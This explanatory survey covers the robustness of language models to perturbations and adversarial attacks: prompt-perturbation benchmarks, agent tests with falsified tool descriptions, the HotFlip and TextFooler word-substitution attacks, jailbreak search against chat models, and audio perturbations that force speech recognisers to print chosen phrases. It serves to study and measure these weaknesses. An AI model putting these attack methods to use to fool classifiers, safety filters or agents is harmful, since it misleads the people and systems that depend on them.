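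Runs of spaces leave every letter in place, so damaged questions are a less likely explanation for Opus 4.5's largest drop. Spaces affect a model because they change how the text is divided into tokens, the fragments it reads. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) kept every character of the prompt and changed only this division. For example, "probable" might be one token or two, "prob" and "able". The OLMo 2 model they tested solved some programming problems under one division and failed them under another, even though it always chose its most probable next token. Training had reduced this sensitivity but not eliminated it.

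Putting quotation marks around the text caused the largest drop in the table, 21.61 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, because the *Brittlebench* scorer accepts only an option letter inside a required tag. With both the quotation marks and worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.67%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so many of its outputs probably contained no answer that the scorer could read.

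Programming tests need even more care. Word-level changes reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 47.56% to 1.83%. Models copied the damage into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the code wouldn't run. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 53.75% to 65.58% when the prompts included extra context.

### Reasoning before answering

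*Brittlebench* also tested whether Opus 4.5 was less sensitive to typos, deleted words and extra spaces when it wrote out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). Accuracy fell by 2.79 points without written reasoning (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%). Reasoning raised accuracy on both clean and altered questions, but it made the drop only about a seventh smaller.

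In the main results, the same three changes lowered Opus 4.5's score by an average of 5.1 points from a clean score of 78.64%. The chain-of-thought analysis excluded questions for which the scorer couldn't extract an answer. It also seems to have pooled all questions, which gives large benchmarks such as MMLU more weight. Either difference could shrink the drop, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

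GPT-5 also rated the written reasoning and gave it slightly lower marks on altered questions. Reasoning with higher marks tended to be followed by correct answers, which the team take as a sign that reasoning helps only when the perturbation hasn't damaged it. But GPT-5 could see the correct answer while marking, so the correlation may partly reflect a bias towards reasoning that reached that answer, despite instructions to ignore whether the model was right.

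### Changes in the rankings

In the *Brittlebench* results, a single perturbation changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, which a uniform drop in scores would not have done. That figure counts any change in the order, including a swap between two neighbours, so it is much higher than the chance that two particular models trade places.

How much the models' ranking changed depended on the edit to the prompt. Without worked examples in the prompt, adding spaces around punctuation gave an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the original order. The typical change was therefore small, since among six models one swap between neighbours gives 0.94 and two separate swaps give 0.89. Line breaks and quotation marks around the text changed the ranking more, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.67. Moving the top model to fourth place would give a similar correlation of 0.66.

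The models' order would sometimes change even without the perturbations if their outputs vary from one run to the next. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have clean averages only 1.7 points apart. Measuring how much of the 63% comes from the perturbations would require rerunning the unaltered benchmark several times and counting how often the order changed.

### Separating hard items from sensitive prompts

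A model can fail on an altered question because the question is hard in any form or because the new form tripped it up. *Brittlebench* separates these by splitting the variance of the results. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model gets item $i$ right under variant $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $p_i$ be the share of variants under which it gets item $i$ right, and $\bar p$ the average of $p_i$ over all $N$ items. Each result differs from the overall average by

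$$Y_{ij} - \bar p = (p_i - \bar p) + (Y_{ij} - p_i)$$

Squaring this and averaging over all items and variants gives the total variance. The product of the two brackets drops out, because the differences $Y_{ij} - p_i$ sum to zero for each item. Since $Y_{ij}$ is always 0 or 1, its variance is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ overall and $p_i(1-p_i)$ within an item. Therefore

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

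The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

Suppose a model answers four items correctly in 100%, 100%, 60% and 40% of variants. Its average accuracy is 75%. The item term is $(0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.1225)/4 = 0.0675$, and the prompt term is $(0 + 0 + 0.24 + 0.24)/4 = 0.12$. The total is 0.1875, so the prompt share is 64%.

A second model answers the same items correctly in 100%, 100%, 100% and 80% of variants. Its average is 95%, and its prompt term is $0.16/4 = 0.04$, a third of the first model's. But its item term is only 0.0075, which gives a prompt share of 84%. The second model therefore has the higher brittleness score, even though it is more accurate and more stable. Because the score is the prompt term's share of the model's total variance, it is meaningful only alongside the absolute drop or the prompt term.

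Guessing can also produce a high share. A model that always guessed among four options would be right about 25% of the time on every item, so almost all its variance would count as prompt sensitivity.

*Brittlebench* reports prompt shares of roughly half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. Grouped by benchmark, the share exceeded half on MMLU and GPQA. The paper suggests that these benchmarks are saturated, meaning that many models have become similarly competent on them. Guessing could also explain the results for GPQA and the smaller models. The shares also depend on the perturbations chosen, and a harsher set would raise them.

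The prompt term does detect changes that average accuracy misses. *perturber*, the software library of ready-made perturbations, includes one that swaps commonly confused words, such as "their" and "there". This swap barely changed the average accuracy of any model tested, but around fifty of each model's answers changed.

### Why one run per prompt is not enough

Language models often choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. *Brittlebench* ran each variant only once. For the item that the second model got right in 80% of variants, four variants in five may always work while the fifth always fails, or every variant may work 80% of the time, with the wording making no difference. A single run per variant can't distinguish these two cases, and the method counts the variance of 0.16 as prompt sensitivity in both.

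Repeated runs would separate them. Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that the model answers variant $j$ of item $i$ correctly. If the tester gives $J$ variants equal weight, the variance within the item splits again:

$$p_i(1-p_i) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j (q_{ij}-p_i)^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j q_{ij}(1-q_{ij})$$

The first term is now prompt sensitivity alone, and the second is random variation between runs. In the first case above, prompt sensitivity is 0.16 and random variation is 0. In the second case, the values are swapped. A tester has to estimate each $q_{ij}$ from a limited number of runs, which adds noise. With ten runs per variant, the second case would still show an apparent prompt sensitivity of about 0.016, which the tester would need to subtract.

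*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) proposes measuring the random part directly by drawing new answers to the same question with a new random seed. It also recommends comparing models question by question, which can reveal much smaller differences.

*Brittlebench* reduced random variation in Opus 4.5's answers by setting the model's temperature to zero, which largely removes the random choice of tokens. It treats the remaining variation as negligible in its derivation and describes its prompt term as an upper bound. Repeating the runs would be expensive, because running each of 15 perturbations ten times would require 150 passes through each benchmark for each model.

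### Agents with equal clean scores

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file reader or a calendar. A mistake at one step can affect everything after it. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two agent benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon covers work across several software applications. The models were newer than those in *Brittlebench* and included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

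They altered the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier steps, or the tool descriptions. In each place they removed information, added irrelevant information or inserted errors, giving 12 kinds of change. Many of these changes don't preserve meaning in the sense used so far. A second language model checked that each task could still be solved, and agents could ask a simulated user for any necessary fact they lacked.

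Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the unaltered APEX-Agents tasks. On the altered tasks, Hunyuan scored 54.1, a drop of 15.5%, and Qwen scored 36.4, a drop of 43.1%. On Toolathlon, Hunyuan's score fell more than Qwen's, by 48.1% compared with 40.8%. Claude Opus 5's score fell by 15.8% on APEX-Agents and 11.6% on Toolathlon, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by 5.7% and 12.6%.

With only 25 tasks and one attempt at each, a clean score of 64 has a standard error of up to about ten points, so the two models with equal scores may not be equally capable. One model's score fell much more than the other's on APEX-Agents, but the order reversed on Toolathlon, so neither model is more robust on both benchmarks.

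The edits to tools that were hardest to notice lowered success the most. Rewriting a tool's description lowered Hunyuan's success rate by 21.1 points, while adding a fake tool or removing a real one lowered it by about five. A missing tool causes a visible error, but a tool with a false description still works, so the agent gets no warning. Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding on the original. The agent never said that anything might be wrong in 27 of them, and it did not question its inputs in any of the 30.

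### Shared definitions

IBM Research released *perturber* in October 2026. To make such studies comparable, it gives each perturbation a fixed name, a list of settings and, where chance is involved, a random seed. For rule-based perturbations, two laboratories that use the same settings and seed get the same altered text. Perturbations that depend on a language model, such as paraphrases, can differ each time. An optional add-on reproduces ten of the *Brittlebench* perturbations using that project's own code.

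The library's developer also had a language model judge whether each change preserved meaning. Layout and padding changes passed every time, and word-level changes passed 74% of the time. The test used only six source texts, and its standard was whether the whole message kept its meaning, which is stricter than whether the gold answer stayed correct. Some of the judge's decisions were also doubtful. For example, it accepted a rewrite that changed the beginning of a question from "What is the capital of France" to "Why did the capital of France".

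Common definitions would solve only part of the problem, because *perturber* is designed to let researchers choose which perturbations to include in each study and how strongly to apply them. Two laboratories using the same software could therefore choose different sets of perturbations and report brittleness scores that can't be compared.

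## Searching for word substitutions that change a classifier's answer

A classifier can give the right answer under thousands of random changes to a sentence and still fail when one particular word changes. A search algorithm can find that word by measuring how the model responds to each change and using the result to choose the next one. The classifier's accuracy on the sentences found this way is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy, but only if the changes don't alter the correct answer. The main dispute about this kind of test is how often the changes meet that condition.

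### Estimating the effect of one swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a white-box attack on a classifier that reads news stories letter by letter and sorts them into four topics. In a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's answer from World, the correct topic, with a probability of 57%, to Science/Technology, with 95%.

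A text of 100 characters from an alphabet of 70 allows 6,900 single-character swaps. Testing each one would mean running the classifier 6,900 times. HotFlip instead estimates the effects of all the swaps from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The estimate concerns the loss $J(x, y)$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label $y$. In the Soweto story, the loss rose from 0.56 to at least 3.0 because the probability of the correct label, World, fell to at most 5%.

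The network receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose place in the list identifies the character. Let $x_i^{(a)}$ be the entry for character $a$ at position $i$. Swapping $a$ for $b$ lowers $x_i^{(a)}$ from 1 to 0 and raises $x_i^{(b)}$ from 0 to 1. The backward run gives the slope of the loss with respect to every entry, so to a first approximation

$$J(x', y) - J(x, y) \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

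For instance, if the slope is −0.4 for "d" and 1.5 for "P", the estimated rise is 1.9. HotFlip computes this difference for every position and every character and picks the largest.

A slope is accurate only for tiny changes, and a swap changes two entries by a whole unit each, so the swap with the highest estimate may not be the most damaging. HotFlip therefore keeps the ten most promising altered texts, recalculates the slopes for each, and makes more swaps, up to 10% of the characters. An attack counts only if the classifier actually gives the wrong answer, so a poor estimate can make the search miss a failure but can't make it report a false one.

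This search made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories, a much higher rate than random character changes achieved. The network builds its representation of a word from the letters, and changing one letter can change that representation a lot. After "local" became "loral", the nearest words included "moral" and "coral". People had much less trouble sorting the altered stories, with a median accuracy of 85.71%, compared with 87.49% on the originals.

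The same formula works for whole words, but swapping a word can easily change a sentence's meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the new word to be similar to the old one and to have the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. Under these rules, they could mislead a film-review classifier by changing one or two words in only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. In one of them, a negative review said that "Enigma" was a good name for such an obtuse film, and changing "good" to "terrific" misled the classifier.

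### TextFooler on one film review

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that succeeds far more often. It is a black-box attack, but it needs the classifier to return a probability for each label. One of its targets was this negative review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality."

The word swaps below are the ones TextFooler made. The probabilities and the order of the swaps are invented for illustration.

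TextFooler starts by ranking the words. It deletes each word $w_i$ from the sentence $X$ and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls:

$$I_i = p(y \mid X) - p(y \mid X_{\setminus i})$$

Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.96 for the full sentence and 0.70 without "contrived". The importance of "contrived" is 0.26. If "totally" scores 0.11 and "situations" 0.08, the attack tries replacing the three words in that order. When deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's importance. It skips function words such as "the".

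TextFooler then looks for replacements for "contrived" in a word embedding, which gives each word a list of numbers so that related words have similar lists. This embedding had been adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. TextFooler takes up to 50 of the nearest words and discards any with a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the original, using a sentence encoder (a network that turns a whole sentence into a list of numbers). It then discards candidates that make the sentence too different from the original.

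The classifier then scores each remaining version. If none changes the label, TextFooler keeps the one that most lowers confidence in the correct label. Suppose this is the version with "engineered", which lowers confidence to 0.74. Replacing "totally" with "fully" then lowers it to 0.58, and replacing "situations" with "circumstances" lowers it to 0.45. The classifier now answers "positive", so the search stops. If several candidates had changed the label at that last step, TextFooler would have taken the one the encoder rated closest to the original.

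The review now describes characters in "impossibly engineered circumstances" who are "fully estranged from reality". Any reader would still call it negative.

### How far accuracy fell in 2019

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. WordCNN processes short runs of words, and WordLSTM processes the words in order. BERT, a Google network from 2018, was trained on a large body of general text before it was trained on the task. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the attack.

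| Texts | WordCNN | WordLSTM | BERT | Words changed (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 78.0 → 2.8 | 80.7 → 3.1 | 86.0 → 11.5 | 16.7% |
| Whole film reviews | 89.2 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 0.3 | 90.9 → 13.6 | 6.1% |
| News topics | 91.5 → 1.5 | 91.3 → 3.8 | 94.2 → 12.5 | 22.0% |
| Real or fake news | 96.7 → 15.9 | 94.0 → 16.4 | 97.8 → 19.3 | 11.7% |

These are historical results. This version of BERT had 110 million parameters, which is tiny beside current models.

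Much of the attack's effect came from choosing which words to replace. When Jin and colleagues picked the words at random and kept the rest of the method, including the number of words changed, BERT's accuracy on film review sentences fell to 68.3% instead of 11.5%. They still searched for the most harmful replacement at each position, so random synonyms would presumably have lowered accuracy less.

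Most of the failures on film reviews were also specific to the model under attack. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the altered reviews that had fooled WordCNN, about the same as its accuracy on unaltered reviews. Altered natural language inference pairs fooled other models more often, with models other than the original target classifying between 49% and 68% of them correctly.

In the fake news test, TextFooler could easily make real articles look fake to the classifier, but making fake articles look real was much harder. Someone spreading false stories would need to do the latter, so the after-attack accuracy in the table probably overstates what such a person could do.

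### Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

Jin and colleagues had people label some of the altered examples. Their labels matched those for the originals 92% of the time on 100 film reviews and 85% of the time on 100 inference pairs. But Jin and colleagues also found bad swaps. One replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money to another. In an inference example, replacing "kid" with "girl" changed the correct answer from entailment to neutral, because a running kid need not be a girl.

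Morris and colleagues argued that such problems were common enough to change the conclusion. They set out four constraints that an altered text may need to satisfy, depending on the attack's purpose. It should keep the original meaning (semantics), add no grammatical errors (grammaticality), share most of its characters with the original (overlap), and not look tampered with (non-suspicion).

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and an older attack, GeneticAttack, which evolves altered texts over many generations. Judges rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4 that the researchers had set. In one review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" had become "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found that 38% of the perturbations introduced errors.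 Judges shown a mix of real and altered sentences could tell them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The judges in the TextFooler paper had been much more generous, with an average similarity score of 0.91 out of 1 for film reviews. Morris and colleagues think this is partly because of the question the judges were asked, since people may call two sentences "similar" when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning.

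Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its rules. They raised the minimum similarity for swapped words to 0.9 and for sentences to 0.98, on a scale where 1 is identical, and rejected any swap that the grammar checker flagged. These are the attack success rates against BERT:

| Dataset | TextFooler | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Whole film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
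| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (inference) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI (inference) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Success rates fell by between 71 and 88 points, and the judges' ratings for meaning rose to about 4. The fall does not equal the share of TextFooler's attacks that were invalid, because a strict threshold also rejects good synonyms. The word-similarity rule had the largest effect. Without it, success rates returned to between 52.9% and 87.1%.

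The low rates don't seem to be caused by a weak search. Under the same strict rules, GeneticAttack's more thorough search succeeded on 12.0% of film review sentences, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's search, but used about 4,400 queries per sentence rather than 27. It also succeeded more often than TextFooler's search under the original, looser rules, so TextFooler's higher published success rate came from its looser constraints. Success rates are of little use for comparing two attacks' algorithms unless both attacks follow the same rules.

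Training on invalid examples can also harm a model. Adding TextFooler's altered reviews to BERT's training data slightly lowered its accuracy on normal reviews, while adding the stricter version's examples did not. Neither set of examples made BERT significantly harder to attack, although Jin and colleagues had reported that such training raised accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7%.

### Why the filters let bad swaps through

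Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the bad swaps to the methods that propose and filter them. The PWWS attack takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, without checking which meaning the sentence uses. In "I highly recommend it", the word "commend" would fit, but PWWS may also choose "urge", a synonym of "recommend" in another sense. Of 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in news stories, only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, and 75.4% belonged to a different sense.

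Word embeddings did worse. On average, a list of 30 candidates from the embedding that TextFooler uses contained 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 synonyms in a wrong sense, and about 27 words with no listed relation to the original word.

The filters don't reliably remove these candidates. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with their antonyms, the sentence encoder rated the result about as close to the original as when they used synonyms. When they put an average of 4.37 verbs per story into the wrong form, the grammar checker reported only 0.97 errors. So the stricter attack may have produced grammatical errors even though the checker found none.

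WordNet is a strict standard, however, because a replacement can fall outside its synonym lists without changing the text's correct label. A story about football, for example, can still be about football after the swap. The analysis shows that few of these swaps are true synonyms, but finding out how many keep the correct label requires asking readers.

### What readers made of the altered texts

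In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people about more than 3,000 film and business reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative and said whether a computer had altered it.

| Source of the text | Labelled correctly | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
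| Originals | 88.78% | 21.43% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| All nine attacks | 71.86% | 60.33% |

BAE and CLARE use a language model to propose words that fit the context. Such words can easily have the opposite meaning ("good" and "bad" fit most of the same sentences), and readers of these texts did little better than guessing. Across all nine attacks, about 28% of the altered texts got the wrong label, compared with 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for a difference of about 17 percentage points.

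Readers labelled texts altered by TextFooler correctly almost as often as the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is much better than TextFooler's reputation would suggest. The same readers gave it only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving the original meaning, which agrees with the low ratings that Morris and colleagues found. Both results are possible because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably negative.

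The two standards also give different results for PWWS. Readers labeled about three quarters of its altered reviews correctly, but few of its swaps in news stories were true synonyms. These figures come from different texts, so they aren't strictly comparable, but many swaps based on the wrong sense of a word evidently leave the sentiment intact.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied a much stricter filter in *Adversarial GLUE*. They used 14 attack methods on a standard collection of language tasks, including sentiment, inference and the detection of duplicate questions, then asked five people to label each result. At least four of the five agreed on the original label in only about 10% of cases, and the rest were invalid or ambiguous.

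This rule must account for part of the difference from the 72% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found, because it rejects an ambiguous text even if most readers label it correctly. Unaltered items can fail it too, such as an inference pair on which only three of five annotators agree. The tasks also matter, since changing "kid" to "girl" would rarely affect the sentiment of a review but can change the answer to an inference question.

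The finished benchmark, AdvGLUE, contains 4,978 items. ELECTRA, a network from the same period as BERT, averaged 93.16 on the original tasks and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. The second score doesn't estimate how often ELECTRA would fail on altered text in general, because Wang and colleagues kept a generated example only if it fooled three other models.

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) presents a more general framework for human checks of this kind. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), the framework combines automatic measures with crowd workers' judgements of whether an altered text looks natural, keeps its label and resembles the original.

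### Counting only valid failures

Here is an invented example of how such judgements change a result. A classifier correctly labels 100 texts, and an attack changes its answer on 90 of them. Judges then read the 90 altered texts and decide that 36 still deserve the original label. The usual attack success rate is 90%, but the rate that the test has demonstrated is

$$\frac{90}{100} \times \frac{36}{90} = 36\%$$

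The 36% success rate is a lower bound. In another 54 texts, the search stopped at the first change that altered the classifier's answer, and the judges found that change invalid. The search might have found a valid failure if it had continued. It may also have missed valid failures in the ten texts where it found nothing. The true success rate could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 100%, which puts worst-case accuracy on these texts between 0% and 64%. A tester could narrow the range by having judges reject invalid changes during the search and letting it continue, but this would take considerable work. The lower bound also depends on the judges being right that the 36 successful changes were valid.

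A similar rough calculation for TextFooler multiplies its 86.6% success rate on film review sentences by the 85.9% of its texts that readers labelled correctly, which gives about 74%. The two rates come from different versions of BERT and partly different reviews, so 74% is only a guide, but it is far above the 10.6% that remained under the stricter rules. BERT was very fragile to this search when the altered text only had to keep its label, but fairly robust when the text had to keep its full meaning and grammar.

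### Attackers who don't care how the text reads

Some attackers don't need their text to read naturally. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who alters an illegal PDF to get it past a filter. The people who download it know it has been altered and don't mind, as long as they can understand it. The success rates of the unrestricted attacks are a better estimate of how often this attacker would succeed.

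Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that much harmful text still has to have its intended effect on a reader after it passes the filter. A phishing email in strange English will arouse suspicion, and hate speech that nobody recognises as hateful fails its purpose. They conclude that testers should specify the kind of attacker and choose criteria that fit.

That argument can justify allowing awkward grammar or suspicious word choices, but not substitutions that change the correct label. If a substitution makes a negative review positive, a classifier that labels it positive is correct.

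### Large language models

Recent attacks use language models to write the altered text. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) tests such attacks, which don't need the fixed synonym lists and hand-made rules of earlier methods, on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B in four classification tasks. It reports that the altered texts read naturally, stay close in meaning to the originals, and also fool models that the attack never queried. Fluent rewriting should remove many of the grammatical errors that made TextFooler's changes noticeable. But a fluent sentence can still make a different claim from the original, so the original label may no longer be correct. Research on defences includes *S-GBT* (2026), which concerns provable robustness to word substitution.

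Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that adversarial testing has become harder to do well with large language models. Attacks on image classifiers had a clear goal and a limit on how far they could change the input, so researchers could compare them. Many tests of language models, especially those that try to defeat safety training, have neither an exact definition of failure nor a limit on the input.

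The search is also harder. HotFlip could follow the slope of a loss function, but a goal such as "make the answer harmful" has no such function, so researchers substitute a simpler target, such as the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing. Rando and colleagues describe this search over text as close to random, and note that people often find stronger attacks by hand. A failed automatic search is therefore weaker evidence about the worst case than it was for a small classifier.

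For scientific progress, Rando and colleagues recommend studying narrow problems with formal definitions. They point out that even robustness to small changes in images remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. One reply is that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, where attackers don't keep to any limits. Rando and colleagues grant that demonstrating a real vulnerability can be useful even if nobody can define the harm exactly.

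Word substitution in a classification task fits that recommendation fairly well, even when the classifier is a large language model, because each item has a gold answer and the tester can limit the permitted swaps. But the company that runs the model may update it without notice, so another laboratory can't be sure of repeating the result.

Rando and colleagues warn that a defence can score well merely because it resembles the model that judges it. A similar problem could arise when a language model checks whether text keeps its label after a word substitution. If the judge and the classifier are similar models, the same substitution may mislead both, and the judge would then discard a real failure by the classifier as a change of meaning.

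## Altered audio that speech recognisers transcribe wrongly

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser built on a neural network, uses 16,000 numbers for each second of sound, all between −32,768 and 32,767. A program can raise or lower every one of them very slightly.

Audio therefore suits optimisation much better than text does. Slopes gave HotFlip only a rough estimate of the effect of swapping a letter, but they are accurate for changes this small. Every stage of DeepSpeech, from the first processing of the sound to the letter probabilities, is a calculation with a slope, so a program can work out how each of the 16,000 numbers affects the transcript. It then adjusts them all slightly in the useful direction, recalculates the slopes and repeats.

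### Scoring a transcript with CTC

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this approach to make DeepSpeech output phrases they chose. They first needed a measure of how close the network is to outputting a given phrase.

DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it gives a probability to every letter, to the space, and to a blank symbol, written $\epsilon$. To turn a sequence of symbols into text, it merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. For example, "a a b ε ε b" becomes "abb" because the blanks prevent the two b's from being merged.

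Several sequences, called alignments, can produce the same text. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) adds up their probabilities. Suppose a recording has just two frames, and in each one the network gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. Three alignments produce the text "a":

$$\Pr(\text{a}) = \underbrace{0.4 \times 0.4}_{a\,a} + \underbrace{0.4 \times 0.6}_{a\,\epsilon} + \underbrace{0.6 \times 0.4}_{\epsilon\,a} = 0.64$$

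The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, here about 0.45. It approaches zero as the phrase becomes certain.

The same example shows that the printed text depends on the decoder, the program that picks the final transcript. A greedy decoder takes the most probable symbol in each frame. Here it takes two blanks and prints nothing, although the empty transcript has a probability of only 0.36. A beam-search decoder follows several alignments at once and would print "a".

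### Making DeepSpeech print a chosen phrase

For a recording $x$ and a target phrase $t$, Carlini and Wagner looked for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC}(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

The first term keeps the perturbation quiet, the second moves the transcript towards the target, and $c$ sets the balance between them. Each time the search succeeded, they lowered the loudness limit $\tau$ and continued until they could find no quieter solution. They measured loudness in decibels, by comparing the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the recording:

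$$\text{dB}_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}$$

On this scale, −20 dB means a tenth of the original's peak and −40 dB means a hundredth.

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, a collection of crowdsourced recordings, and randomly chose ten wrong target phrases for each, excluding phrases too long for the clip's frames. They had full access to the network's parameters and counted an attempt as successful only if the output matched the target exactly. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. The mean perturbation was −31 dB relative to the original audio, or a peak amplitude of about 2.8% of the original's. The 95% range was −45 dB (0.6%) to −15 dB (18%).

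The search took up to 5,000 steps per clip. A single step along the gradient, which is often enough to fool an image classifier, could make a transcript wrong but couldn't produce a chosen transcript, because the gradient changes too much over the length of the step.

Minimising the CTC loss also makes the perturbation larger than it needs to be. If the network already outputs "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", minimising the loss will still make the "A" more certain, although only the "X" needs to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage, which fixes one alignment and ignores any frame in which the right symbol is already the most probable. This reduced the mean distortion to −38 dB, a peak about 1.3% of the original audio's. But they could guarantee success only against a greedy decoder. With beam search, the output was often closer to the target than to the original phrase,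 without matching the target exactly.

The method also worked on recordings without speech. DeepSpeech transcribed altered five-second clips of classical music as sentences, with perturbations averaging −20 dB. Hiding speech was easier, as perturbations below −45 dB were enough to make DeepSpeech return no text.

In all these tests, DeepSpeech received the altered file directly. Carlini and Wagner report that the examples stop working when someone plays them through a loudspeaker and records them again. Faint random noise also made the ordinary examples fail. They built examples that survived such noise, but these needed a perturbation about three times as large, and examples that survived MP3 compression needed one between five and six times as large. They attacked only a recogniser whose parameters they could see. They also invited readers to listen to the clips instead of running a controlled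 listening test.

### What listeners notice

Researchers disagree about how often an altered sentence keeps its correct answer, but there is better evidence that people still hear the original words in altered audio. Tay, Ng and colleagues (2021), in another paper titled *Audio Adversarial Examples*, had people transcribe clips made with Carlini and Wagner's method. The listeners' word error rate was 0.07 on clean clips and 0.10 on altered ones, while DeepSpeech's rose from 0.13 to 0.49. Seven people each transcribed 34 clips of one of the seven kinds of audio, so each human figure seems to come from a single listener and is only rough.

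Someone can understand every word and still notice that a recording sounds odd. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tried to prevent this by using auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. For each short stretch of a recording, they calculated a threshold $\theta_x(k)$ at every frequency $k$, below which the recording should hide any added sound. They then penalised the perturbation, whose level at that frequency is $p_\delta(k)$, wherever it exceeded the threshold:

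$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\{p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\, 0\}$$

A perturbation can have a high peak and a penalty of zero if louder parts of the speech mask it, so peak decibels are a poor measure of what people can hear.

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a newer recogniser than DeepSpeech, with full access to its parameters. They paired 1,000 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, with target sentences of about the same length. Lingvo transcribed every altered clip exactly as its target sentence, although it had transcribed only 58.6% of the original clips without error.

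They then recruited 80 people online to judge samples of the audio through headphones:

| Share of answers | Clean audio | Masked perturbation | Carlini and Wagner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Found the clean clip more natural in a pair | 50% expected | 66% | 82% |
| Called the clip identical to the clean one | 85% | 76% | 24% |

A person who hears one masked clip on its own probably won't suspect anything, since the difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. But "imperceptible" is slightly too strong, because listeners who heard both versions chose the clean one well over half the time.

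Qin and colleagues approximated playback through air with a program that simulates the echoes of a room. They optimised perturbations over many random simulated rooms and tested them in 100 new ones. Carlini and Wagner's examples and the masked examples both succeeded 0% of the time in the simulated rooms. The examples optimised for rooms succeeded 63% to 65% of the time, which is high given that Lingvo transcribed only 31% of clean clips perfectly under the same conditions.

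Listeners reported noise in all of the clips with these sturdier perturbations, compared with 6% of the clean clips in that round. Adding the masking penalty reduced the share of clips reported as noisy to 83% but lowered the success rate to about 50%. Qin and colleagues could make a perturbation that was hard to hear or one that worked in most simulated rooms, but not one that did both well. Even the sturdier examples did not fully work when played over the air.

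### Examples made for one recogniser and tried on another

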